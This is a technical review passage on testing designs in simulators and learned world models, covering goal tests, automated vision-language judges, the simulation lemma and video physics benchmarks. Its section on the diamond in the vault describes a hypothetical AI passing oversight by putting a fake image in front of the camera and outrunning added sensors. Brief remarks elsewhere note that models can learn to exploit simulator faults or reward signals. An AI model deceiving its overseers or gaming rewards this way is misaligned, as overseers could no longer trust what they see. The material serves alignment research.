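Feedback worked better than filtering on both tasks, although taking the best of three runs also gave the models more attempts. After 30 rounds on the altitude task, Claude 3.7 had levelled off at 75.7, just below the expert's 76.6.

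The trained model was much smaller and started far worse, with an average landing score of about 2 out of 100. It wrote designs in batches of 64, and training favoured those that scored well. By the end of training, it had designed a rocket that landed within 12 metres of the target in simulation.

The model needed about 3,000 simulated flights to overtake an expert who had ten, and its best scores came on the tasks it had trained on. The result shows that a model can search one design problem very effectively through training, but not that it is a better rocket engineer than the expert. The scores also combine several goals, so the four-point lead on the landing task could come from landing 300 metres closer to the target or from making the rocket 800 dollars cheaper.

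Zhang and colleagues also used a simulator's scores as a reward to train the language model Qwen2.5-14B. The reward for a catapult was the boulder's greatest height multiplied by its distance, or zero if the boulder stayed below 3 metres. Training improved the best machine it produced in a given number of attempts, but mostly by refining details of the same basic design. A reward can also teach a model to exploit faults in the simulator. Filtering and feedback have the same problem.

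### Has anyone built them?

None of these four studies reports building and physically testing a design. Some of the designs couldn't be built. For example, the game's rules let the steam cannons on BuildArena's rockets push equally hard at any speed, which real cannons don't do. A wooden catapult from BesiegeField would be easier to copy, but Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests leave out material properties, manufacturing tolerances and safety margins.

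The rockets in Simonds's study are the closest to something a team could launch. They use commercial motors, and RocketPy has predicted the peak altitude of several real flights to within 2 percent. A 2 percent error would put a rocket 61 metres from its target height and lower its score by one point, which is less than the trained model's 3.4-point lead over the expert.

A real launch is less likely to reproduce the precise landing, because the landing point depends on the wind. A rocket that descends by parachute from 3,000 metres at 5 metres per second drifts 3 kilometres in a wind of the same speed. If the wind is 10 percent stronger than in the simulation, the rocket lands 300 metres farther downwind, which is 25 times the 12-metre miss. A Monte Carlo test with varied winds would show how much of the design's score depends on a single forecast.

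## Deciding whether a simulated outcome achieves the goal

RocketPy calculates where a simulated rocket lands, but Simonds needed a separate goal test to turn the landing point's distance from the target into a score. A goal test can check a condition on physical variables, measure how much the outcome differs from a picture of the goal, or rate the outcome based on the output of a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text.

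### Conditions on physical variables

If the simulator keeps track of positions and speeds, the goal test can be a few lines of code. For the catapult with its bin 20 metres away, and assuming the bin is half a metre deep, it might be:

```
pass if, at the end of the rollout,
    the ball is 19.5 to 20.5 m from the catapult, and
    the ball is 0 to 0.5 m below the height of the rim, and
    the ball's speed is under 0.01 m/s
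```

Checking whether the ball stops where the bin was placed, measured from the catapult, rejects balls that fly over the bin or bounce out of it. But this test can give the wrong result if the bin moves. It fails a ball that stays inside a light bin but pushes it back a metre, and it passes a ball that knocks the bin aside and stops on the ground where the bin used to be. Measuring the ball's position from the bin instead fixes both errors, but whoever writes the test has to foresee them.

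PushT, a common test for robot planners, uses a similar condition. A simulated pusher slides a T-shaped block across a flat surface to a target position. *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026) counts a run as successful if the combined error in the positions of the pusher and the block is under 20 units and the block is within 20 degrees of its target angle. A run can therefore fail even when the block is exactly in place, because the pusher is too far from its own target. This is appropriate if the pusher has to be there for its next job, but not if the goal is only to move the block.

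### Distance to a picture of the goal

A goal is often easier to show than to describe. A designer could photograph a ball in the bin and score each rollout by how much its last image differs from the photograph. But comparing the two images pixel by pixel works badly. If the ball covers 9 pixels, 18 pixels differ whether it lands just beside its target or 10 metres away. A passing cloud might change thousands of pixels even when the ball lands in the bin.

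Planners that use world models therefore usually compare latent states, the lists of numbers by which a learned model represents a situation. A neural network called an encoder turns the goal picture into a list *g*. The world model predicts the list *z* that would follow from the planned actions. The score is the squared distance between them:

*J* = (*z*₁ − *g*₁)² + (*z*₂ − *g*₂)² + …

If each list had only two numbers, a prediction of (3, 1) and a goal of (1, 2) would have squared differences of 4 and 1, for a score of 5. Lower scores are better. Chen's planners use this formula, while V-JEPA 2, another world model, adds up the absolute differences instead.

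The score has no physical unit, so a score of 10 could mean that the block is slightly crooked or that the pusher is on the wrong side of it. Chen ran a planner twice from the same point in one PushT scene, allowing it 4 rounds of improvement at one decision in the first run and 12 in the second. The plan from 4 rounds scored 19.7, and the run succeeded after 25 commands. The plan from 12 rounds scored 10.3, apparently much closer to the goal, but that run hadn't succeeded when it ended after 50 commands. The block finished in a similar position and at an acceptable angle in both runs, so both would have looked successful at a glance, but in the failed run the pusher was out of place. With a second version of the world model, a plan that scored 21.7 succeeded and one that scored 7.5 failed.

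This shows that a better score at one decision can come before a worse result, but it doesn't prove that the distance formula was at fault. The planner made a new plan after every five commands, so a later decision may have spoiled the run, or the world model may have predicted the motion wrongly. This was also the only one of eight scenes in which extra rounds changed the outcome.

A goal picture also includes irrelevant details and leaves out some relevant ones. The photograph of the ball in the bin shows the position of the catapult's arm and the shadows on the floor, but not whether the ball is still moving.

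### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can work from a goal in ordinary words, such as "put the ball in the bin". Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, used one to judge robot policies inside a world model that generates video. Their procedure for a 30-second rollout was:

```
take one frame per second and split the frames into two groups of 15
for each group:
    give GPT-4o the task, the frames and a scoring guide
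    ask for a score from 0 to 5 and a short explanation
result ← the higher of the two scores
```

A score of 5 means success, 2 means that the robot only approached the right object, and 0 covers irrelevant movements. Some of the other scores are for faults in the world model. For example, the policy gets a 3 if the object falls apart in the video as soon as the robot touches it, because a yes-or-no test would count the faulty video as the policy's failure. GPT-4o judges success only from two fixed cameras. It uses the robot's wrist camera just to spot faults, because the generated wrist images are less reliable.

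GPT-4o scored about 100 rollouts an average of about one point higher than the researchers did by hand. It gave some rollouts a 4 or 5 for completing the task even though the scene had hardly changed. Taking the higher of two scores probably makes the scoring more lenient, because one mistaken reading can raise the result. The procedure also skips the second group of frames if the first shows a success, so a robot that puts a cup on a shelf and then knocks it off could still get full marks.

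A judge that is equally lenient to every policy can still rank policies in the right order, and RoboWorld's ranking closely matched one from real robots. But a correct ranking doesn't help someone who has a single candidate and wants to know whether it passed.

### How often automated judges are wrong

Other judges make the opposite mistake and label successes as failures. *OSCAR* (2026), which presents another world model for robots, tested its judge on 100 real videos labelled by people, and the judge's labels matched theirs on 78. The judge correctly labelled 66 percent of the successes and 90 percent of the failures, so it mislabelled far more successes than failures.

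Even so, the same judge would overrate a bad policy. If a policy succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, the judge labels a share 0.66*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*) as successes. A true success rate of 50 percent would therefore be measured as 38 percent, and a true rate of 5 percent as about 13 percent. Missed successes and false successes cancel out at a true rate of about 23 percent. Inverting the formula corrects a measured rate, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on the new videos as on the old ones.

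That is a doubtful assumption. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a judge on about 52,600 records of robots attempting tasks and compared it with general-purpose models. RoboJev looks at ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any others, then calculates a score for each of the answers "true" and "false". Apart from a tiny correction, its probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/0.9)),

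where *d* is the score for "true" minus the score for "false". A lead of 2 for "true" gives a probability of 90 percent.

The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of successes and the percentage of failures that a judge labels correctly. Guessing gives 50 percent. The videos in the first column show the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm that also appeared in RoboJev's training. The videos in the second column come from laboratories or set-ups that were not in its training.

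| Judge | SO-101 arm | Other set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95 | 78 |
| The model RoboJev started from | 88 | 79 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93 | 78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92 | 74 |

The GPT and Claude models saw only four frames, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with RoboJev's. Extra training helped RoboJev on the familiar arm but not on other set-ups. The general-purpose models, which had no such training, also did much worse on the other set-ups, so those films are probably harder to judge. Some outcomes can't be judged from film. Of 200 clips that hobbyists and researchers shared online, a human viewer found 65 too unclear to label.

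*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) examines what makes a film hard to judge. They tested 13 mostly older or smaller models on 2,197 attempts from 14 collections, and the best reached a balanced accuracy of 77 percent. The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but scored close to chance when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. None exceeded 60 percent on assembly tasks of that kind. The one model whose reasoning they studied closely tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear.

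More reasoning didn't fix this, and a majority vote of the three best models scored only two points higher than the best model alone. Cropping the video to the part that decided the outcome also raised the score by about two points, and by 11 on one simulated collection. For a catapult, the judge would see a close-up of the bin. If the simulator tracks the ball's position, checking that position is more reliable than either method.

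### "Safe" and "comfortable"

Some goals are harder to express as positions and velocities. "The bridge is safe" is a claim about everything that might reasonably happen to the bridge, so one rollout can't show that it's true. An engineer might instead require that, for every load on a list, no part carries more than half the stress that would break it. A simulator can check that condition, but people have to choose the loads and the safety margin. A footbridge could pass with a heavy lorry parked on it but still sway dangerously when a crowd walks across in step, and the check would miss this if nobody had put a walking crowd on the list.

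"The patient is comfortable" is harder to check than a goal stated in physical quantities. A simulation of a hospital bed can calculate the pressure on each patch of skin, and a designer could require it to stay below some limit. But two patients under the same pressures may feel quite different, and a Newtonian model has no variable for how either of them feels. Testing for signs of discomfort, such as restlessness or a pained face, is worse, because a patient who is heavily sedated or strapped down would pass, and a planner that searches widely enough might propose either. Asking patients is a better test, but it requires real patients or a model good enough to predict their answers.

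In a physics engine, one line of code can test whether a diamond is still in the vault, because the engine stores the diamond's position. The test is harder when the model predicts only what a camera will see.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A learned model takes a camera's images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose video they would rate highly. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them only by the predicted video.

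Suppose one sequence of actions lets a thief take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video shows a diamond on its pedestal, so people approve the plan. The model's prediction is correct, because the camera would show a diamond. The error is in the goal test, which accepts the plan even though the diamond is gone. This differs from a plan that appears to succeed only because the model predicts its results wrongly.

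Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest for solutions, describes two worlds that produce identical camera images. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. Any test that depends only on the images must give the same answer in both worlds, so looking harder at the video wouldn't help.

One could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues consider this sensible, but doubt that it would always stop a system capable of very elaborate plans. They also think it dangerous to depend on adding sensors faster than the system finds ways around them. One could also refuse to use plans that nobody understands, but they worry that such plans may work so well that somebody uses them anyway.

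One proposal is to train a second network, called a reporter, to read the model's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the model predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a screen in front of it displays one, its calculations must include information about the screen. There is some evidence that models contain information they don't output. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites studies in which language models could estimate whether their own answers were right, and in which researchers recovered information about what is true from a model's internal numbers.

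People can supply correct training answers only for situations they understand. A reporter that translates what the model has computed into human terms would get all of those right, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two disagree only when the video would mislead a person, and nobody has reliable answers to train on for those cases.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that if the people giving feedback are always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, no method that judges a system only by its behaviour can guarantee that the system is honest. If those people make mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, a fully capable system will learn to reproduce their judgments, including the mistakes. The theorem doesn't establish how often training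 would go wrong in practice, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings.

Christiano and colleagues considered several such methods, including a preference for the simpler reporter. Translating a few concepts might well be simpler than imitating a whole person. But if the model represents the room as a vast number of atoms, working out which ones make up "the diamond" could be more complicated than imitating the person.

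The thought experiment applies to tests that use predicted images, so it matters for video world models and the judges that evaluate their output. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that uses of a predictor other than planning may not need access to the information inside it. Choosing between plans probably does need that access. A physics engine avoids the problem because a screen in front of a simulated camera doesn't change the diamond's simulated position, but somebody would have to program the thief into the engine.

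### When the model changes and the goal does not

Stating the goal in terms of the model's own variables, such as the diamond's position, protects it from faked images but ties it to that model. Suppose a catapult simulation uses a physics engine that treats the ball as a single point, and the test checks whether that point is inside the bin. If the designer switches to an engine that treats the ball as 10,000 connected particles, the ball could split on the rim and 6,000 particles could fall in. The old test can't then determine whether the goal was achieved, because the ball no longer has a single position.

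de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of things and states that a model contains. One of de Blanc's examples is a machine that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If its designers replace its model with a quantum one that has no atoms as basic objects, the goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

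De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and then apply the old goal. The worked example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at either end, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. A program searched for the translation under which each model best predicts the other's movements and observations, and found this one:

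```
five-place model         four-place model
1 (left end)        →    1 (left end)
2                   →    2
3                   →    2 or 3, about half each
4                   →    3
5 (right end)       →    4 (right end)
```

Each place in the new model gets the average score of the old places it translates into. The right end therefore scores 1 and every other place scores 0, as most people would expect. This result is clear because the agent can recognise the ends in both models. If its goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the same table would give the new second place a score of 1 and the middle place about 0.5, but the original goal doesn't determine whether the middle place should get that score.

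De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. It works only for models with a limited number of separate states, it assumes that the agent's senses and movements stay the same, and it takes too much computation for large models.

A goal stated in a model's variables may need translating whenever the model changes. A goal that refers only to what the agent observes would not, because the camera produces the same kind of images whichever model the agent uses. De Blanc rejects this solution because the agent could then manipulate its own observations, as happens in the vault.

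### Translating by purpose

People seem to handle such changes without much trouble. A physicist who learns that location has no exact meaning in quantum mechanics still knows that stepping out of a sixth-floor window is dangerous. One explanation is that concepts are tools for getting what people want, and the everyday idea of location is still the best one for avoiding a fall. When a concept stops fitting, people adjust it to suit its purpose. For example, owning land once seemed to include owning the air above it. After aeroplanes were invented, asking every landowner for permission would have made flying impractical, and a plane high overhead did the owner little harm, so people changed their idea of ownership.

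On this view, whether the broken ball achieves the goal depends on what the bin was for. Getting 6,000 particles out of 10,000 is a failure if the catapult's owner wanted to collect balls for the next game, but a partial success if the aim was to clear rubbish off a lawn. De Blanc's method can't make this distinction, because it only compares how the two models behave.

A planner needs a source for its purposes. The physicist still feels pain and hunger whichever theory of physics turns out to be true, but a planner has nothing similar unless someone builds it in. If it gets its purposes from a reward signal, it may learn to produce the signal without doing the job. People also disagree about purposes, as landowners and pilots probably did.

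### Goals stated over a readable model

Some AI safety researchers propose building world models whose variables people can read, and stating goals in terms of those variables. In one version, the designer draws a boundary around part of the simulated world and describes what should go in and come out. For a fusion power plant, water goes in, and helium and electricity come out. A planner then searches for actions that make the simulated region match that description.

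A battery and a leaking helium balloon also fit the description. Adding requirements can rule them out, but the designer then has to think of radiation, toxic chemicals, waste heat and anything else that might cross the boundary. Supporters of this approach reply that people can divide the work into small tasks, such as designing the plant's electrical substation, and check each result. This helps when a reviewer can recognise a bad plan on sight, but it helps less when the plan is a long list of harmless-looking steps and one of them is dangerous, such as opening a valve that fires a loose nut across the room.

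The proposal also depends on learned models having variables that people can recognise. Supporters hope they will, because some ways of dividing up the world, such as treating a diamond as one object, are useful to almost any system that makes predictions. A learned model might still contain several overlapping versions of "diamond", or none if its training never required one.

Even with a readable model, someone has to confirm that a variable tracks the diamond and not just the image of a diamond. Engineers could simulate thefts in which they know where the diamond went and check that the variable follows it. But they can't do this for thefts that nobody understands, which are the ones Christiano and colleagues' reporter had trouble with.

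## Learned world models: how they predict, and whether they follow physical laws

A world model learns how things move from recordings, while a physics engine calculates it from equations. To build a world model of the catapult, an engineer could film thousands of throws and note the settings for each. The model might learn the laws behind the motion, or only what the filmed throws tend to look like. If it learns only the latter, its predictions could be wrong when someone uses it to test a catapult that nobody has filmed.

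### Predicting the next state

Each training example consists of a situation, an action and what happened next. Training repeats one small correction:

```
repeat many times:
    (state, action, next state) ← a moment picked from the recordings
    prediction ← model(state, action)
    error      ← difference between prediction and next state
    adjust the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error
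```

The parameters are the numbers inside the neural network, often billions of them. Nothing in the loop mentions force, mass or gravity.

The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model's prediction as a probability distribution, in simplified form *p*(next state | current state, action). For a ball balanced on the rim of the bin, the model might give a 60 percent chance of falling in and a 40 percent chance of falling out. A model that could predict only one outcome might put the ball somewhere between the two positions, where no real ball would end up.

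A single photograph of a ball in mid-air doesn't show its velocity, so many world models calculate a latent state from several past images and actions. A neural network then predicts the next state from the current state and an action, whereas a physics engine would calculate it using *F* = *ma*. To produce a rollout, the program feeds each predicted state back into the model along with the next action.

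### Video, latent states and programs

Some world models predict video. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted six video generators to show a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Each model receives the last 2 seconds of video and the ceiling's upcoming motion, and generates the next 2 seconds of video. People can watch the result, which makes mistakes easier to notice, but the model has to predict every pixel, including shadows and reflections that don't matter for the goal.

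Other models predict only latent states. The model in *DINO-WM* (2024) builds on DINO, an encoder already trained to turn images into latent states. It predicts how the latent state will change after an action, and a user can give it a new goal by supplying a new picture. Another such model is V-JEPA 2-AC, a version of Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 that takes a robot's actions as input. These models can ignore a flickering shadow, but people can't read the ball's position directly from their output.

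A third kind of world model is a program that people can read. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented OneLife, which infers the rules of a survival game from a single playthrough. A language model plays the game with instructions to discover how the game works. For every change in the game's state, a language model then writes a small law in Python that specifies when it applies and what effect it has. For example, a law might apply whenever a zombie is near the player and predict that the zombie moves closer.

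Many of these laws are wrong, so OneLife gives each a weight and adjusts the weights to fit the recorded playthrough. The probability of an outcome *v* is proportional to

*φ*₁(*v*)^*θ*₁ × *φ*₂(*v*)^*θ*₂ × …,

where *φ* is the probability that a law gives to the outcome and *θ* is the law's weight. Suppose only one law applies, and it gives an 80 percent chance that a zombie moves left and 20 percent that it moves right. A weight of 1 leaves those chances alone, a weight of 2 raises the first to 94 percent, and a weight of 0 makes them equal, which removes the law's influence.

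Khan and colleagues tested whether OneLife could pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, the rest of which broke the game's rules. It ranked the true state first 19 percent of the time, compared with 8.5 percent for random guessing. But when they used it to simulate two plans in each of three situations, it ranked the better plan higher every time. The plans averaged about 18 steps and differed greatly. In one situation, the choice was between making a pickaxe before mining stone and trying to mine without one. The game also supplies a complete description of its state, which a camera pointed at a catapult would not.

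### When to learn a model instead of writing one

A hand-written engine is usually better when people know the physical laws and can measure their inputs, as with a tennis ball's flight. A learned model is more useful when the equations are hard to write, as with a tangled elastic band, or when the only information about the scene is a picture.

Li and colleagues' test with swinging lamps shows the second advantage. The time a lamp takes to swing depends on its effective length. With the correct length, the standard pendulum equation predicted the lamp's position with an average error of 11.5 millimetres. With a wrong length, the error rose to between 175 and 214 millimetres. The video model Wan was given the same wrong length but erred by only 38 or 39 millimetres, because it estimated the length from the picture and the number it was given had almost no effect on its prediction.

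Video models can also require a lot of computing. In another set of tests, a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan took 66 minutes of computing per video. At that rate, a Monte Carlo test with 10,000 rollouts would take more than a year of computing, while a physics engine could calculate 10,000 simple throws in seconds.

### Small errors over a long rollout

A world model that is very accurate over one step can be badly wrong after a hundred. The smaller catapult's ball, for example, travels 10 metres in about 143 steps of a hundredth of a second. A single error of 0.1 percent in its horizontal speed at launch would move the predicted landing point by 1 centimetre. But if a learned model predicts the speed 0.1 percent too high at every step, the errors compound, because each step starts from the speed predicted by the last. By the end, the predicted speed is 15 percent too high and the predicted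 landing point is 75 centimetres too far, well past a bin half a metre wide.

A learned model can do worse than this, because its own errors lead it into situations its training didn't cover. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on simulated planetary orbits, then gave a network the first 50 positions of an orbit and had it predict the next 50, one at a time. The first predictions were nearly right, but the errors grew so quickly that the planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space.

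Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this. The network then had to predict the correct next position from slightly wrong earlier ones, like those it gets in a rollout. A moderate amount of noise worked best, since too much hid the orbit.

To measure how much of the error in their lamp videos came from earlier predictions, Li and colleagues replaced the model's last 2 seconds of video with correct video before each new prediction. After the first 2 seconds, this removed 61 to 76 percent of the error in the lamp's horizontal position, depending on the model. Step size also mattered, as it does in a physics engine. Keeping fewer frames from each of Wan's predictions before making the next one caused the simulated swing to die away up to twice as fast.

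### The simulation lemma

A theorem called the simulation lemma limits how far a model's errors can distort its estimate of a policy's value. The policy earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. Its value is its expected total reward, with each step counting *g* times as much as the step before, where *g*, the discount factor, is slightly less than 1. If *g* is 0.99, a policy that always earns the full reward has a value of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

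Let *e*_R be the model's largest error in predicting the reward for a step. Let *e*_P be its largest error in predicting the next state, measured in total variation, which is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. For example, if a ball on the rim falls in 60 percent of the time and the model predicts 59 percent, the error is 0.01. The lemma is

value error ≤ *e*_R/(1 − *g*) + *g* *e*_P/(1 − *g*)².

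The proof takes one step at a time. Let *D* be the largest possible value error from any starting state. The first step adds a reward error of at most *e*_R. The model also misplaces up to *e*_P of the probability. At worst, this swaps the best possible future, worth 1/(1 − *g*), for one worth nothing, which adds at most *g* *e*_P/(1 − *g*). The remaining steps add at most *gD*. So

*D* ≤ *e*_R + *g* *e*_P/(1 − *g*) + *gD*,

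and solving for *D* gives the lemma.

If the model predicts rewards perfectly, with *g* = 0.99 and *e*_P = 0.001, the value error is at most 9.9 out of a possible 100, so an error of one part in a thousand per step could change the score by about a tenth of its range. If *e*_P is 0.01, the limit is 99, which is nearly the largest error possible.

The lemma overstates the danger partly because it counts some errors twice. Once a simulated machine has wrongly broken down, it can't wrongly break down again, but the proof lets it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, corrected this and obtained

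value error ≤ 1/(1 − *g*) − (1 − *e*_R)/(1 − *g*(1 − *e*_P)).

This lowers the limit from 9.9 to 9.0 in the first example, and from 99 to about 50 in the second. No formula that uses only these quantities can give a lower limit, because some models have errors this large. For example, a catapult might earn a reward of 1 on every throw and never break, which gives it a true value of 100. If the model gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking permanently after each throw, the model's estimate is 91.

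Most errors do far less damage than that. A typical error might move the ball by a centimetre and have no effect on the next throw. The lemma also uses the model's largest error across all states, including those the policy never reaches. A version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead uses the average error over the states that the policy visits in the model, which is often much smaller.

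Total variation is also a poor measure for moving objects. If a model predicts one exact position for the ball and is a millimetre off, all of its probability is in the wrong place. Then *e*_P is 1, as it would be if the ball were a kilometre off, and the lemma gives an error bound of 9,900, although the error can't exceed 100. Engineers therefore learn more from comparing rollouts with real throws than from the lemma. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that progress has to come from training models differently, since there is little room to improve the analysis.

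### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Accurate predictions don't prove that a model has learned the laws of motion. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions very accurately from their elliptical orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits by the force of gravity, which also acts on falling apples and stones thrown by catapults.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

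They then trained the network further to output the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1 percent of the points, and the network's forces at the other points were badly wrong. In a larger test on thousands of simulated systems, another program searched for the formula that best matched the network's output. It found a different wrong formula for each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all.

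A planet's path reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass, which could make the task impossible. In the larger test, Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the network the correct force at two points on each test orbit, so it only had to work out how the force changes with distance. The same search also found Newton's law when they replaced the network with a simple model that received the true masses and positions.

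Liu and colleagues traced the failure partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated label, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the network received as input.

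With only two past positions, the network calculated something very close to Newton's force. A simple formula could recover the force from its internal numbers almost perfectly. With 100 past positions, the force was harder to recover, but the length and width of the ellipse were easy. This makes sense, because over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

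To predict a third position from two, a network needs the acceleration, which comes from the force. If it is given 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse through them and follow the curve.

The network that fitted ellipses made better predictions because the extra positions made it less sensitive to small errors. But an ellipse fitted to past positions can't show where a spacecraft will go after it fires its engine. Liu and colleagues suspect that networks that calculate forces would work better in unfamiliar situations, though they did not test this.

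### Testing video models on mechanics

Testing commercial video models is harder, because the scale and speed of a generated video are unknown. A ball that seems to fall too slowly could be a large ball far away, or the video could be in slow motion. In *Principia*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing two objects in the same video. For example, two blocks of different mass that slide down equally steep ramps of the same material should reach the bottom together, whatever the scale or speed of the video.

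They filmed real experiments on eight phenomena, including falling, friction, collisions and pendulums, and edited some of the opening frames to vary the surroundings. This gave 529 scenes. Six video models received the first frame of each scene and a written description, and generated the rest. For most of the phenomena, the score was

*S* = 1 − |*F*₁ − *F*₂| / (|*F*₁| + |*F*₂|),

where *F*₁ and *F*₂ are quantities that should be equal, such as the two blocks' sliding times. If one block takes 20 frames and the other 30, the score is 1 − 10/50, or 0.8. A high score therefore still allows a large error.

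The best model, Wan2.2-14B, averaged 0.42, and Google's Omni and Veo 3.1 scored 0.41 and 0.38. All six scored about 0.8 on VBench, a common test of how good videos look. They did worst on collisions in which a ball released from higher up a ramp should push a block farther. No model ordered the distances correctly in more than 7 percent of cases. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so many of the videos probably didn't show a usable collision.

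Vision-language models weren't much better at noticing such errors. The best of four was right 66 percent of the time when judging whether a video obeyed the physical law, which is another reason not to rely on these models as the only goal test.

In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, several of them newer, on 40 tasks that also covered light, liquids, melting and magnetism. They generated 1,280 videos and measured quantities such as angles, periods and water levels. In one task, a ball is thrown at 45 degrees. Without air resistance, its greatest height should be a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, as with the catapult that throws 10 metres and reaches a height of 2.5 metres.

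The table gives scores out of 100 for the two best models and Wan2.2 on the tasks closest to testing a catapult, and on one task that all eight models did well.

| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Wan2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water settles to the same level in connected vessels | 97 | 98 | 93 |
| A ball bounces lower each time | 91 | 88 | 86 |
| A ball falls freely | 30 | 26 | 23 |
| A ball flies through the air | 29 | 39 | 10 |
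| Two balls of equal mass collide | 25 | 26 | 15 |
| Average of all 40 tasks | 58 | 55 | 36 |

These scores combine up to 15 points for keeping the scene consistent, for example by not letting objects vanish, with up to 85 for physics, so they aren't percentages of correct videos. A video that fails the consistency check gets no physics points, so a low score can mean that the experiment never properly took place. Every free-fall video passed the check, so failed checks don't explain the scores on that task. The eight models averaged 27 points on it, including at least 12 for consistency.

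The measurements seem sound under good conditions. When Gao and colleagues ran them on 480 animations with correct physics, the average physics score was 97.5. On generated videos, the scores ranked pairs of videos the same way a human judge did 52 percent of the time, while human judges agreed with each other 57 percent of the time. People also find the videos unconvincing. In *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026), 459 people rated videos from eight models, and the best two averaged 3.3 out of 5.

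The results show that someone can't give one of these video models a picture of a catapult and trust its prediction of where the ball will land. They are weaker evidence about a model trained for that task, because most of the tested models had learned from general video, and a picture and a sentence don't specify a launch speed.

### A hanging lamp in an earthquake

Li and colleagues trained six existing video models, including a version of Wan2.2, on 5,206 simulated videos of hanging lamps shaken by recorded earthquakes. The training rewarded the models only for matching the videos and included no physics loss (a penalty for breaking a physical law). Before this training, none of the models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

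The videos followed this equation for the lamp's angle *θ*:

*θ*″ + 2*ζω*·*θ*′ + *ω*² sin *θ* = −(*a*/*L*) cos *θ*.

Here *θ*′ and *θ*″ are the angle's speed and acceleration, *ω* is the natural rate of swing, *ζ* sets how quickly the swing dies away, *a* is the ceiling's acceleration and *L* is the lamp's effective length. Li and colleagues tested three consequences of the equation and of the lamp's rigid rod, each harder to learn from the videos than the last.

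The lamp should swing most when the ceiling moves back and forth at the lamp's natural rate, and all six models reproduced this. The rod should also keep the lamp on a circular arc, so the lamp rises at both ends of its swing, which five of the models reproduced.

Finally, wide swings should take slightly longer than narrow ones. The time for one swing is roughly proportional to 1 + *θ*₀²/16, where *θ*₀ is the largest angle in radians, so a swing of 60 degrees takes about 7 percent longer than one of 10 degrees. This effect accounted for only 0.74 percent of the motion in the training videos, measured by squared distance, but five models reproduced it when given 2 seconds of a correct swing to start from.

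To check whether the models had copied the timing from those 2 seconds, Li and colleagues replaced the 2 seconds with a false swing whose timing didn't depend on its width. The models still continued with nearly the right timing. In another test, the researchers halved, changed or stopped the shaking partway through, and Wan's lamp responded accurately in 60 of 63 cases.

A model that reproduces a physical law in one test can seem to lack it in another. Wan was the only model that usually produced a swing with the right timing from a single picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees. In Hunyuan's video, the lamp stayed where it was, as if there were no gravity, although Hunyuan had passed the same test when given 2 seconds of video. A single picture doesn't show whether the lamp is moving, and the training videos always started with the lamp at rest.

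Impacts were harder for Wan to learn. Li and colleagues also trained it on a block that rocks from side to side and hits the floor. A real block loses speed suddenly at each impact, but the block in Wan's videos lost only about a third as much speed as it should have. They suggest that impacts are too brief to have much influence on training. The result of a catapult test depends on an impact when the ball hits the rim of the bin.

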